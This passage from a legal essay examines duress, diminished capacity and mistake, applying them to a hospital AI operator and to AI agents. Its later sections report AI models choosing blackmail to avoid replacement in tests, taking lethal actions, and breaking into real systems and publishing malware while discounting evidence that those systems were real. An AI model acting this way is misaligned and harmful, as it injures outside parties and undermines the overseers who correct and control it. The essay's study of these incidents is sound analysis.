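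In the ICTY's *Erdemovic case* (1997), the judges held by three votes to two that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people. Judges McDonald and Vohrah found no settled international rule. Countries in the continental European tradition generally allow the defence even for murder, while most countries with English-style common law do not. The two judges therefore relied on policy, arguing that criminals should not be able to give their agents immunity by threatening them, and that soldiers accept the risk of death as part of their work. A court could still reduce the sentence because of the threat, if necessary to nothing.

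In his dissent, published by the ICTY, tribunal president Antonio Cassese argued that duress could excuse killing under the same strict conditions as other crimes. One condition is that the crime must not be out of proportion to the threatened harm, which usually rules out killing an innocent person to save oneself. But if the rest of a firing squad would have shot the victims anyway, a soldier who refused would have died without saving anyone. Cassese imagined a van driver who unknowingly brings prisoners to their execution and must then shoot one or be shot. He doubted that society could reasonably expect the driver to die.

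Cassese did not think a lighter sentence solved the problem, because any conviction implies that the accused should have behaved differently. This is a good objection to the majority's rule, but his alternative requires a court to decide what would have happened if the soldier had refused, and the soldier may be the only witness. The judges sent the case back because Erdemović had not understood the charges when he pleaded guilty, and he eventually received five years. The Rome Statute of 1998 is closer to Cassese's view, since it allows duress as a defence to killing if the person does not intend to cause more harm than he is trying to avoid.

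### The elements of duress

English courts and most American ones require roughly the following:

- Another person threatens death or serious injury to the defendant or to someone close to her.
- The threat is meant to make her commit this particular crime.
- The threatened harm is imminent.
- She has no reasonable way to escape it.
- A person of reasonable firmness would have given in.
- She did not voluntarily expose herself to the risk of such threats.

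Courts apply these requirements strictly. As the CPS explains, a threat of serious psychological injury is not enough. One defendant's duress defence failed because he could have gone to the police at any time in two and a half years. Courts also compare the defendant with a person of reasonable firmness, who may share the defendant's age, sex, serious disability or recognised mental illness. They do not take into account the defendant's low intelligence, or a tendency to give in to pressure unless a psychiatric condition causes it.

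The Model Penal Code, a model statute from 1962 that many American states have drawn on, is wider in some ways. It covers a person coerced by the use or threat of "unlawful force against his person or the person of another", if "a person of reasonable firmness in his situation would have been unable to resist". It does not require a threat of death or serious injury, or that the harm be imminent. The New York State Senate's *Duress* shows that New York added "imminent" and "physical" when it adopted similar wording. New Jersey's highest court stayed closer to the Code in the case of a man who completed a false medical report under threats. According to PastPaperHero's *State v. Toscano*, the court held that the threat need not be immediate and ordered a new trial, although the man had never contacted the police.

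Under the Model Penal Code, someone who recklessly gets into a situation where threats are probable cannot use duress as a defence to any crime. Someone who does so negligently loses the defence only for crimes that require only negligence, but those are among the crimes an operator is most likely to be charged with.

English law does not allow duress as a defence to murder or attempted murder. The House of Lords' *Regina Respondent and Howe Appellant* (1987) applied this rule to people who help at the scene as well as to the killer. Oddly, the defence is available for conspiracy to murder. Most American courts exclude murder too, although the Model Penal Code does not. In Australia, the committee that drafted a model criminal code found no principled reason for the exclusion, according to the federal Attorney-General's Department.

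The exclusion would rarely affect the hospital operator. If a patient died, she would probably be charged with manslaughter, to which duress is a defence in English law. She could face a murder charge only if she intended death or serious injury, and an English jury may infer that intention if she knew that switching off the server was virtually certain to cause either.

### Deadlines, targets and dismissal

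The table applies the elements to three kinds of pressure that an operator might face at work.

| Element | 60-second deadline | 40 approvals an hour | "Approve this or you're fired" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of death or serious injury | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Aimed at this particular act | Fails: she may also refuse | Fails: other approvals would count | Met |
| Imminent harm | Fails: only the decision is urgent | Usually fails | May be met |
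| No reasonable escape | Fails if refusing is safe | Usually fails: she can miss the target | Usually fails: she can refuse and contest the dismissal |
| Reasonable firmness | Nothing to resist | Doubtful | Arguable |
| No voluntary exposure | Met | Met | Met |

A deadline alone is not a threat, because it limits her time without penalizing either answer. It may fall under the sudden emergency doctrine instead. If she reasonably believes that patients will die unless she approves, English law offers a related defence, duress of circumstances. This defence covers dangers that don't come from a threat, but the danger must still be of death or serious injury, and her response must be reasonable and proportionate.

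The target does not count as duress, partly because the manager has not told the operator to approve a dangerous request. In *R v Cole* (1994), a loan shark threatened a borrower and his girlfriend with serious violence unless he repaid a debt. The borrower robbed several building societies to get the money. He could not plead duress because the loan shark had not told him to commit robbery. The rule seems harsh when a person has no lawful way to meet the demand, and an operator may be unable to meet a target without approving requests unread. But unlike the borrower, she does not face violence if she fails.

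A bonus for fast approvals is even further from duress. As Finkelstein explains in *Duress* (1995), the defence covers threats but not unusually attractive offers, such as a well-paid job for a poor person who agrees to commit a crime.

A manager who tells the operator to approve a particular request or lose her job comes closest to duress. The demand is specific, and she may have good reason to believe the threat. But losing a job is not a physical injury, however serious the consequences. In *R v Dao* (2012), the Court of Appeal took the view that even a threat of false imprisonment was not enough. American law also requires the threatened harm to be unlawful, and employers can often dismiss people lawfully, though not always for refusing to endanger patients.

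The exclusion in *Hasan* would not apply to the operator, because taking a hospital job is not like joining a gang. Her role might still count against her, because Cassese noted that some countries deny the defence to a person with a special legal duty towards the victim. A court could find that someone who guards the ward's monitoring system has such a duty.

### Blackmail by an AI agent

In variant C of the hospital example, the agent itself makes the threat. Anthropic tested for similar behaviour in 2025 by placing 16 models from several developers in fictional workplaces. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the best-known scenario. A model with access to a company's emails learned that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The researchers left the model two real options, accepting replacement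 or trying blackmail.

Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both chose blackmail 96 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate Nolan reports, at 79 percent. The researchers said they had deliberately forced "binary choices between failure and harm", and that real workplaces usually offer more alternatives. We therefore can't use these figures to estimate how often an agent would threaten a hospital operator.

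They are also out of date for Anthropic's own models. *Teaching Claude why* (Anthropic, May 2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. Anthropic adds that its audits cannot yet rule out every situation in which Claude might take catastrophic action on its own. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other failures by leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

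The engineer in the simulation would not have needed a defence for giving in, because keeping software running is not a crime, but the hospital operator would need one because approving what her agent demands would endanger patients. A threat to reveal her affair does not give her the defence of duress. Exposure might destroy her marriage, but it does not involve death or serious injury and is not "force" under the Model Penal Code. She could also weaken the threat by telling her husband or reporting the agent. Even if courts counted threats to reputation, they would have to weigh her embarrassment against the danger to patients.

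Some elements of duress might be easier to prove when a machine makes the threat. It could send a person's private messages to everyone she knows within a second of her refusing its demand, so the harm would be imminent and the police could not prevent it. She also could not deter the machine with the threat of prison. But the threatened harm would still be to her reputation, so it would not meet the requirement of physical injury.

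Suppose instead that the operator is working in a server room where the agent controls the doors and the fire-suppression gas, and it threatens to suffocate her. A court should not find the threat unbelievable just because software made it. In another of Anthropic's scenarios, most models took actions that led to an executive's death, in some cases by cancelling an emergency alert, although the company called the set-up "extremely contrived". If the operator reasonably believed the threat and could not get out, she would have a strong plea of duress.

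She might still have to show that the threat came from "another person". This would hardly matter in England, where duress of circumstances covers dangers without a human source, but it could decide the case in America. The Model Penal Code has a separate defence for choosing the lesser of two evils, which applies whatever the source of the danger, but only if the defendant prevents more harm than she causes. An operator who endangers four patients to save herself may fail that test and still satisfy the test for duress. She would then need a court to treat the agent's gas as "unlawful force". The Code's definition of that phrase, written for self-defence, helps her a little because it includes force by attackers who lack intent or mental capacity. Finkelstein thinks it arbitrary to distinguish the two defences by the source of the threat, and this example supports that view, because the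 operator's fear and options would be the same whether a man or a program controlled the gas.

### Excuse, justification or something else

Theorists disagree about why duress should be a defence. If it is a justification, the threatened person did the right thing by choosing the lesser evil. The American scholars LaFave and Scott take this view. Four states' criminal codes classed duress as a justification when Finkelstein wrote in 1995, and Peter Westen and James Mangiafico also defend it as one in *The Criminal Defense of Duress* (2003). The requirement of reasonable firmness gives this view some support. A jury that acquits has decided that a reasonable person would have given in, and it sounds odd to say that someone who behaved like a reasonable person still did wrong.

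Finkelstein objects that the lesser-evil theory does not fit the law's other requirements. If reducing harm were the point, a threat to break someone's finger should excuse a parking violation, and a certain harm should not have to be imminent. The theory also gives strange results when the threat is a bluff. A person forced at gunpoint to rob a bank would be justified if the gun was loaded but only excused if it was empty, though she had the same reason to be afraid.

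Joshua Dressler argues in *Exegesis of the Law of Duress* (1989) that duress is an excuse because the threatened person had no fair opportunity to obey the law, a view close to Brink and Nelkin's. His textbook *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022) quotes the Model Penal Code's official commentary, which calls it "hypocritical" to impose a standard that judges would not say they could meet themselves. English law also fits the view that duress is an excuse, since a person who helps someone acting under duress remains guilty of the full offence.

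The excuse theory should not depend on saying that the person acted involuntarily. Dixon filled in forms at two gun shows, knew what she was doing and did it for a reason. Finkelstein describes a distinct kind of excuse, which she thinks many theorists have missed because they assume that people are fully to blame for any bad thing they do intentionally. On her account, the defendant accepts responsibility and admits that the act was bad, but argues that it was understandable and came from a trait we approve of, such as loyalty or prudence. This explains why we sympathise with a father who robs a shop to save his children, even though we don't approve of the robbery.

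Finkelstein's account fits Dixon's fear for her daughters well, but it needs some limit on prudence, because an operator who endangers a ward to keep her salary is also prudent in a sense. Under Gardner's version of the character theory, the limit depends on how much courage others may expect of someone in her role. Finkelstein also assumes that a single rationale should explain the whole defence, which seems doubtful after *Hasan*. The requirement of reasonable firmness reflects what we can fairly ask of people, while the rule on voluntary exposure exists partly to discourage them from joining gangs.

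### Economic pressure at work

The law takes the threat of a broken leg more seriously than the threat of losing a job, even though a broken leg usually heals and a worker who loses her job may also lose her home and, in the United States, her family's health insurance. This difference is hard to explain if the duress defence exists because we should not punish people for doing what most of us would do. An official commentary published by the Hawaii State Legislature gives almost exactly this reason for the defence, and nothing in that reason limits the defence to physical force.

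LaFave and Scott would accept threats to property or reputation when the crime is minor enough. Australia's federal code already takes a similar approach. The defence depends on whether committing the offence was a reasonable response to the threat, and the code does not list the harms that count. Such a defence would also help the people with the least power to object. Cassese observed that a soldier of low rank is less likely to have a real moral choice, and a night operator on a temporary contract may be in a similar position. If her manager tells her to approve or leave, even a light sentence would leave her with a criminal conviction for failing to give up her livelihood.

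Almost every instruction an employer gives carries an implicit threat of dismissal. If that threat excused crimes, a company could protect its staff from prosecution by making it explicit. McDonald and Vohrah's concern about criminals granting immunity to their agents is even more serious here, because threatening to dismiss someone is easy and usually legal. The law can also still deter someone who is afraid for her job. Hobbes and Bentham thought that no penalty could seem worse than immediate death, but prison can seem worse than unemployment.

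A lost job is also easier to remedy than a death or injury. A tribunal can order an employer to compensate or reinstate someone it dismissed for refusing to endanger patients, but it can't restore a patient's health. The law can therefore require the operator to refuse, provided that it protects her from the consequences in practice. If she gives in, a judge can reduce her sentence to reflect the pressure. Unlike a wider defence for the operator, making the employer liable puts the cost on the organisation that created the pressure and could have removed it, and gives the injured patient someone to claim against.

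These arguments are convincing when the crime endangers life, but weaker when it is minor. Suppose the manager orders the operator to tick a box saying she has checked a server for patient data when she has not, and the server turns out to hold none. If the false statement is an offence, she could lose the job she lied to keep because of the conviction, even without any other punishment. Under a defence based on whether she responded reasonably to the threat, a court could acquit her of that offence but still convict her if she had approved the shutdown knowing that patients depended on the server.

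## Diminished capacity and the overloaded operator

In variant D of the hospital example, the operator looked at the screen for her 300th request of the shift, took in nothing and approved it. The closest criminal law doctrine is diminished capacity. She cannot plead duress, because nobody threatened her, and nobody misled or hurried her either.

Lawyers use the term "diminished capacity" for two different pleas, which Morse (2023) distinguishes in *Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered*. In the "mens rea variant", the defendant uses evidence of a mental abnormality to show that she lacked the state of mind the offence requires. She is denying that she committed the offence, so Morse thinks the plea needs no name of its own. In the "partial responsibility variant", which is a partial excuse, she admits every element of the offence but says that the abnormality made her less than fully responsible.

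Suppose a prosecutor charges the operator with knowingly endangering patients. If she was too tired to realise that the shutdown affected any patients, she did not endanger them knowingly, and the charge fails. If she realised that it did but was too tired to think sensibly about the danger, she is guilty, and her exhaustion can only reduce her blame.

### Clark v. Arizona

In the early hours of 21 June 2000, 17-year-old Eric Clark was circling a block in Flagstaff, Arizona, in a pickup truck with loud music playing. A uniformed police officer, Jeffrey Moritz, pulled him over using the lights and siren of a marked car. Less than a minute later, Clark shot Moritz, who died soon after. Prosecutors charged Clark with intentionally or knowingly killing a police officer on duty.

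Nobody disputed that Clark had paranoid schizophrenia. Witnesses said he believed that aliens, some disguised as government agents, were trying to kill him and that only bullets could stop them. He kept a bird in his car to warn him of poisoned air. His lawyers wanted to use this evidence in two ways. They argued that he was insane, which he had to prove by clear and convincing evidence. They also argued that if he took Moritz for an alien, he did not know he was killing a police officer. The second argument is a claim of mistake of fact that uses his illness to explain the mistake.

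The trial judge considered Clark's illness only in deciding whether he was insane, found that he had known his act was wrong, and sentenced him to life in prison. The US Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Clark v. Arizona* (2006, reproduced by FindLaw). Arizona let courts consider what Clark had said and done when deciding whether he knew Moritz was an officer, but not expert evidence about his disease or his capacity to form the required state of mind.

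Justice Souter gave two main reasons for allowing this rule. First, a state may presume that people are sane and make defendants prove otherwise. That burden would mean little if Clark could use the same expert evidence to attack the mental element, where he would need only to raise a reasonable doubt. Second, Souter thought such evidence could mislead. The two psychiatrists in the case agreed on the diagnosis but disagreed about whether Clark could tell right from wrong, and the defence's expert admitted that nobody knew exactly what had been on Clark's mind.

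Justice Kennedy wrote for three dissenters, who considered the blanket exclusion irrational and unjustified, the New York Times reported. They had a good point about the burden of proof. The prosecution had to prove that Clark knew he was shooting an officer, and a mentally healthy defendant could have responded with any evidence of an honest mistake. Still, the evidence against Clark was strong, since he had reportedly told people a few weeks earlier that he wanted to shoot police officers. The Court also allowed states to restrict such evidence without requiring them to do so.

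Arizona's rule would probably do little harm to the hospital operator's case, because she could show her exhaustion through the shift log and her colleagues' descriptions of her, which are evidence of what happened and not a diagnosis.

### Why California abolished the defence

California's courts had gone much further than Arizona's. From 1949 they developed a defence that let killers argue that mental illness or intoxication had made them incapable of the premeditation or malice required for murder. In November 1978 Dan White, a former city official, climbed through a window of San Francisco City Hall with a gun and killed Mayor George Moscone and Supervisor Harvey Milk. Defence psychiatrists testified that he had been severely depressed. One mentioned that he had been eating junk food, which the press turned into the "Twinkie defence". The jury convicted White of voluntary manslaughter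 instead of murder, and crowds rioted in San Francisco that night. He was sentenced to less than eight years in prison.

The state legislature responded with a bill intended to abolish diminished capacity (Teevan, 1983, *Senate Bill 54*), and voters approved a similar measure in 1982. The voters' text, reproduced in Public.Law's *Penal Code section 25*, begins, "The defense of diminished capacity is hereby abolished."

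California abolished only part of what was called diminished capacity. According to Public.Law's *Penal Code section 28*, a defendant may not use mental illness to show that he was incapable of forming an intention, but when the crime requires a specific intent, he may use it to show that he did not form one. The state therefore kept a narrow form of the mens rea variant and ruled out partial responsibility. Jurors may struggle to separate the inability to form an intention from the failure to form one, because the best evidence of the failure is often the inability.

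### Diminished responsibility in England

England has a partial responsibility defence in section 2 of the *Homicide Act 1957*, which Parliament rewrote in 2009. A defendant charged with murder must prove that:

- she had an abnormality of mental functioning;
- it arose from a recognised medical condition;
- it substantially impaired her ability to understand the nature of her conduct, form a rational judgment or exercise self-control;
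- it explains what she did, because it caused her conduct or contributed significantly to it.

If she succeeds, the court convicts her of manslaughter instead of murder. As with other excuses, anyone who helped her may still be guilty of murder. The impairment must be substantial, and the Court of Appeal thought it would be wrong to tell jurors that any impairment beyond the trivial was enough. The UK Supreme Court agreed in *R v Golds* (2016).

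An exhausted operator might well satisfy the third requirement, since someone who takes in nothing on a screen can hardly form a rational judgment about it. She would usually fail the second, because being worn out after a long shift is not a medical condition, though narcolepsy and sleep apnoea are. The World Health Organization classifies even burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition.

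A diagnosis would rarely help her, because the defence applies only to murder and she did not mean to hurt anyone. The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences Summary of the Consultation Paper* (2026) explains that partial defences exist mainly to spare less culpable killers the mandatory life sentence, which English law imposes only for murder. For every other offence, the judge can reflect reduced culpability in the sentence. The other partial defences to murder are narrow too. Kennefick (2022) lists loss of control or provocation and, in certain circumstances, excessive force.

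The mens rea variant does not help much either. A careless worker usually faces a charge based on negligence, so she has no intent to disprove. Saying she was too tired to notice the danger comes close to admitting the charge.

Infanticide is an exception because it does not require a recognised disorder. A mother who kills her baby within a year of birth, while her mind is disturbed because she has not recovered from the birth, can have a charge of murder or manslaughter reduced to this lesser offence. Nobody has to show that the disturbance caused the killing. The Law Commission wants to keep the law of infanticide partly because diminished responsibility leaves out severe social, economic and personal pressures. English law has accepted, for one group of people, that circumstances can reduce the grade of an offence without a diagnosis.

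### The trial of Hadiza Bawa-Garba

The best-known English case about an overloaded professional concerns a doctor. On the morning of 18 February 2011, Jack Adcock, a six-year-old with Down's syndrome and a history of heart surgery, arrived at Leicester Royal Infirmary limp and unresponsive. He was in septic shock from pneumonia, and he died that evening.

*Bawa-Garba v GMC* (Burnett, Etherton and Rafferty, 2018) summarises what went wrong. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician, was the most senior junior doctor on duty in the children's assessment unit. She had recently returned from 14 months of maternity leave, and this was her first shift in an acute setting since then. She was also covering the emergency department and the ward, without the more junior doctor who would normally have helped her. She had worked 12 or 13 hours without a break. The hospital's computer system failed,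 so the results of blood tests she had ordered at about 10.45 am did not reach her until about 4.15 pm.

She first treated Jack for a stomach infection. An X-ray taken at noon showed pneumonia, but she did not look at it until three. She then prescribed antibiotics, which the nurses gave him an hour late. The blood results pointed to infection and organ failure, and the prosecution said she failed to act on them properly. At half past four she told a consultant about the pneumonia and a high level of an inflammation marker in Jack's blood, but also said that he was much better and "bouncing about". She spoke to the consultant again at half past six and raised no concerns. In her defence she relied on the computer failure, the staff shortage and the conduct of a nurse, Isabel Amaro, who had switched off Jack's oxygen monitor without telling her.

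In 2012 prosecutors told Bawa-Garba that they would not charge her, but changed their minds after an inquest. In November 2015 a jury convicted her and Amaro of gross negligence manslaughter and acquitted the ward sister. Mr Justice Nicol sentenced both to two years in prison, suspended for two years.

In June 2017 a medical tribunal suspended her from practice for 12 months. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, thought this too lenient and appealed. The High Court agreed in January 2018 and ordered her removal from the medical register. In August the Court of Appeal reversed that decision and restored the suspension.

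### Where the hospital's failures counted

| Stage | What the court or tribunal had to decide | How the hospital's failures counted |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, 2015 | Was her own care "truly exceptionally bad", and did it contribute to the death or its timing? | Hardly at all |
| Sentencing, 2015 | How much punishment did she deserve? | In her favour |
| Tribunal, 2017 | What sanction would protect the public and its confidence in doctors? | In her favour |
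| High Court, 2018 | Did the tribunal respect the jury's verdict? | Could not reduce her fault below what the jury had found |
| Court of Appeal, 2018 | Was the tribunal entitled to choose suspension? | The tribunal could weigh them |

Nicol told the jurors that they might think the hospital was at fault but "must set those feelings aside". They were not to rank the people who had contributed to Jack's death. The prosecution and the defence agreed not to show the jurors the hospital's own investigation into its failures. The jurors did hear about the broken computer system, but it was relevant mainly to what Bawa-Garba could have known before the results arrived.

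At sentencing, Nicol noted that the ward was busy and could not turn children away, that she had not been lazy or selfish, and that she might have shared responsibility with others. The Court of Appeal called the sentence "conspicuously light", because 12 months of immediate imprisonment was at the bottom of the usual range. The tribunal later listed failings by nurses and consultants, staff shortages, poor handovers and the lack of automatic review by a consultant.

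The High Court thought that by relying on such failings the tribunal had replaced the jury's view of her culpability with a milder one. Burnett and colleagues disagreed, because the jury had judged her past conduct while the tribunal had to decide what would protect the public in future. Gross negligence also comes in degrees, so a tribunal can accept that a doctor's care was exceptionally bad and still find her less culpable than others convicted of the same crime. The Judiciary of England and Wales' press summary, *Bawa-Garba (Appellant) v General Medical Council (Respondent)* (2018), describes the choice of sanction as one "about which reasonable people may reasonably disagree".

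The Court of Appeal's approach seems right for a disciplinary sanction, but it left her conviction in place. The hospital's failures made her penalties lighter but did not change the offence she was convicted of. The judge and the tribunal gave weight to her workload, but apparently not to her exhaustion. The double shift was part of her defence, yet neither the tribunal's list of mitigating factors nor the sentencing remarks that the Court of Appeal quotes mention it.

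The case for excusing her has limits. The tribunal noted that her failings were numerous and continued for hours, and that she did not ask senior colleagues for help. She could have asked during either of two conversations with a consultant. An overloaded worker may still be able to tell someone that she cannot do everything.

Judges now have clearer instructions about workload. Nicol had no sentencing guideline for gross negligence manslaughter, but one came into force in November 2018. It treats stress, pressure, or a lack of support or training as mitigating if it was beyond the offender's control and contributed to the negligence.

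### The Selby rail crash

Gary Hart was also short of sleep when he drove to work on 28 February 2001. He had spent much of the night on the phone to a woman he had met through a dating agency. His Land Rover ran off the M62 motorway near Selby in Yorkshire and onto a railway line, where a passenger train struck it, derailed and hit a freight train. Ten people died. Hart denied having fallen asleep, but a jury convicted him on ten counts of causing death by dangerous driving, and he received five years in prison.

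Courts blame a driver who falls asleep for driving on when he should have realised that he might, which is a form of prior fault. Blaming him for failing to steer would make little sense, because he could not steer while asleep. Hart had chosen to stay up and to drive, whereas a hospital had put Bawa-Garba on a long shift with too few colleagues, and she could not easily leave a ward full of sick children.

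Tiredness excused neither of them. Their sentences are a poor measure of how much it mattered, because the offences and the numbers of deaths differed. English sentencing guidelines show its effect more clearly. Under them, driving while knowingly deprived of sleep makes an offence more serious, whereas pressure that a negligent worker could not control makes hers less serious. Whether exhaustion counts for or against someone therefore depends largely on how she became exhausted.

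That test is harder to apply when tiredness builds up slowly. In a 2003 experiment, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues restricted volunteers to four or six hours in bed a night for two weeks. The volunteers' attention kept deteriorating, but after the first few days they reported feeling only slightly sleepier. Hart almost certainly knew he had barely slept, but a worker who loses a little sleep every night may not know how impaired she is. That makes it less fair to blame her for carrying on.

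### The case for a general partial excuse

Morse and the philosopher David Brink think the law should recognise partial responsibility for crimes in general. Verdicts seldom reflect degrees of responsibility, and a fairly low level of capacity is enough for full guilt. Someone who barely reaches that level receives the same verdict as someone with no impairment. If punishment should match what people deserve, the impaired person is likely to be punished too harshly. A judge may correct this at sentencing but does not have to, and two judges may treat similar defendants differently.

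Brink would ideally grade responsibility on a continuous scale from none to full. He accepts that judges and jurors could not use such a scale, because they cannot detect small differences and would not know how to respond to them. Brink and Morse therefore both want at least one category in the middle. Adding more would match punishment to responsibility more closely, but the Netherlands tried a five-grade system and it did not work. Morse doubts that courts could manage even two intermediate categories.

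Under Morse's proposal, the defendant would raise partial responsibility at trial and the jury would decide it. The legislature would fix the reduction in punishment, with smaller percentage reductions for more serious crimes. For example, it might take 10 percent, or two years, off a 20-year sentence and 40 percent, or about five months, off a one-year sentence. Giving smaller reductions for serious crimes is a compromise with public safety, since an impaired killer and an equally impaired thief have the same claim to partial responsibility.

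Whether exhaustion can excuse someone depends on which causes of impairment the law accepts. Johnston, in *Imperfect Insanity and Diminished Responsibility*, proposes a general partial excuse but limits it to mental disability, which would leave out most exhausted workers. Morse and Brink would drop the requirement of a mental disorder from the full defence of insanity, so that extreme stress or lack of sleep could qualify if it was not the defendant's fault and left her unable to tell right from wrong. Few tired people are that badly affected, and the hospital operator knew that endangering patients was wrong. But the same reasoning applied to a partial excuse would cover her, because the excuse would depend on her impairment rather than its medical name.

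### Objections

The Law Commission's explanation of partial defences is also an argument against extending them, because a further defence achieves little if a judge can already choose a light sentence. The Commission's proposals would narrow the existing defences by dividing murder into two degrees and allowing partial defences only for killings with intent to kill, since only those would carry the mandatory sentence. These plans are provisional. According to the Commission's *Law of homicide* (2026), a consultation paper on defences is due in summer 2027 and a final report in 2028.

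A light sentence does not change what the public calls the offender, though. The Commission itself thinks labels should reflect culpability, and suggests verdicts such as "murder with diminished responsibility". If the verdict should record the reduced responsibility of someone who meant to kill, it is hard to see why the reduced responsibility of someone who was only careless should not be considered until sentencing.

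Proof is a more serious difficulty. Morse points out that nobody has an objective test to distinguish a person who could not control herself from one who did not. A once-popular psychological theory held that self-control weakens with use, like a muscle, which would have supported an excuse for an operator on her 300th decision. But Morse notes that later research has undermined it. He thinks courts can assess failures of understanding and reasoning much more reliably, so the operator would have a stronger case if she claimed that she could no longer take in information, rather than that her willpower had run out. Even then, a laboratory test of her attention a week later would reveal little about her state when she made the decision at three in the morning.

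A general excuse would also bring more expert witnesses into court, and Morse, who has worked as a forensic psychologist, thinks courts already hear too much questionable expert testimony. California's experience suggests that one notorious verdict can be enough to get such a defence abolished.

Negligence raises a problem that Morse does not discuss. In deciding whether an operator's conduct was grossly negligent, jurors already ask how far it fell below what they could expect of her. If her workload lowers that expectation and also counts as a partial excuse, she gets credit for it twice. A court could avoid this by considering the workload when it sets the standard of care and reserving the excuse for her own reduced ability to meet that standard. In practice, jurors would find it hard to separate the two questions, because the 299 earlier requests are evidence on both.

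### The 300th request

In the original example the patient survives with a lasting injury. English law has no general offence of injuring someone by negligence, and the main offences of causing serious injury require at least recklessness, so the operator's exhaustion could matter a good deal. She could argue, as Clark did but without the illness, that she took in nothing and so was not aware that this shutdown endangered anyone. A prosecutor would reply that she knew she had stopped reading requests about equipment on which patients might depend. She knowingly took a risk if she had noticed this an hour earlier and carried on, but not if her attention had slipped without her noticing.

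The prosecutor could more easily prove an offence under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which makes it an offence for employees to fail to take reasonable care for people their work affects. That offence does not require awareness of the risk, so her exhaustion would count only in mitigation unless the jury thought she had taken reasonable care.

If the patient had died, the charge would be gross negligence manslaughter, for which the prosecution must prove that a serious risk of death was obvious and reasonably foreseeable at the time. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes properly and missed the condition that killed him. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because the danger would have been obvious only to someone who had done the examination. The operator could similarly argue that the danger was obvious only to someone who had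 read the request, but her argument is weaker because the facts were on the screen in front of her.

She might also argue that failing to read one request after 299 others is not "truly exceptionally bad". Her case is better than that of Bawa-Garba, whose failings continued for most of a day. The Law Commission's proposed wording would help her a little, because the test would be how far her conduct fell below what others could reasonably expect "in the circumstances", which would include a shift of 300 approvals. But if the trial went like Bawa-Garba's, the hospital's decision to plan that shift would get little attention until after the verdict.

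Under Morse's proposal, a jury considering partial responsibility would have to ask how impaired she was and whether the impairment was her own fault. To answer, it would need to hear who set the workload, whether anyone could have relieved her, and what happened to operators who asked for relief. She would have a strong claim to the excuse if the hospital had planned 300 approvals and provided no relief, but not if she had ignored an offer of relief at the 200th request or come to work after a night on the phone. Either way, the jury would hear the kind of evidence about the hospital that Bawa-Garba's jury never saw.

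## Whether an AI system can itself be excused

The defences discussed so far belonged to people, but if a misled operator can have an excuse, perhaps a misled agent can too. The agent in variant B of the hospital example may have relied on false information, such as an old inventory that listed no patient data on the server. Several Claude models were in a similar position when they entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Their instructions falsely stated that they were in a simulation without internet access.

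### Four tests that reached the internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of these incidents on 30 July. Anthropic's longer assessment in September added a fourth. In each test, the model had to find a secret held by a fictional organisation. An outside company had built the test environment, and a configuration error left it connected to the internet. The instructions did not say which systems the model had to leave alone.

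| Model | What its written reasoning stated | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | Published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The internet was a sealed replica | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | It recognised a real company's name and stopped |
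| Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise | Downloaded and altered a company's user records | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The systems belonged to the exercise | Took control of an outside system and read one person's details | It reached its usage limit |

The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the exercise when it could no longer reach its target. An error in the testing software prevented this, and the model tried seven more times.

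Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The Institute had deliberately given it internet access, so a configuration error cannot explain what it did.

### Was the mistake reasonable?

When a person acts on false information, courts ask whether she believed it and whether she had reason to doubt it. Anthropic's investigators asked much the same questions about their models and concluded that the models had discounted considerable evidence that their surroundings were real.

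The investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run, without what came before it. The copies judged that 79 percent of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its actions. This comparison resembles the legal test of what a reasonable person would have concluded, with copies of the accused model in place of the reasonable person.

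The comparison probably exaggerates the model's error. The copies had to say whether the evidence was real, while the original model mentioned the matter only when it came up in its reasoning. The copies also had not seen the instruction that there was no internet access. A sensible employee gives some weight to what her employer tells her, and the exercise's intended target really was simulated.

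Another experiment is more damaging to the excuse. The investigators reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, and added signs that the systems were real. It then acknowledged that they might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent, but still went ahead in roughly 45 percent of them, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the same route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 percent of reruns.

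A mistake normally excuses someone because she would have acted differently had she known the truth. By that standard the false instruction did matter, since the model stopped when it had no room for doubt. But it carried on when the harm was only possible, and a person who did that knowingly would be legally reckless. Anthropic also calls the behaviour reckless, but uses the word more loosely to mean a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. It calls Mythos 5's assessment of its surroundings "negligent" because the model never tested them systematically.

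Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When investigators interrupted its run with questions, it answered 89 percent of the time that the company was real, and 75 percent of the time that it had permission to enter the company's system. When they asked who had given that permission, it always admitted that it had none. The basic English offence of unauthorised access requires the person to know that she lacks permission, so a human tester who likewise believed she had it might not have committed the offence, however careless she had been. She would still have been at fault for not asking, much like the lawyers who never looked up their cases.

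The internal research model did check at length whether the internet was real, but reached the wrong conclusion. It later recognised a real company and stopped, which would count in a person's favour. But when investigators reran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time, so luck seems to have played a large part. A court can't rerun a human defendant's decision to find out whether he stopped from good character or by luck.

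It is harder to say whether Mythos 5 honestly believed it was in a simulation. It admitted possible harm in 27 percent of answers when told that no operator would read the reply, and in 13 percent otherwise. Tools for reading the model's internal activity showed weak signs of doubts it had not written down. The investigators found no evidence that it was aware of being dishonest. They sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

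### What Anthropic got wrong

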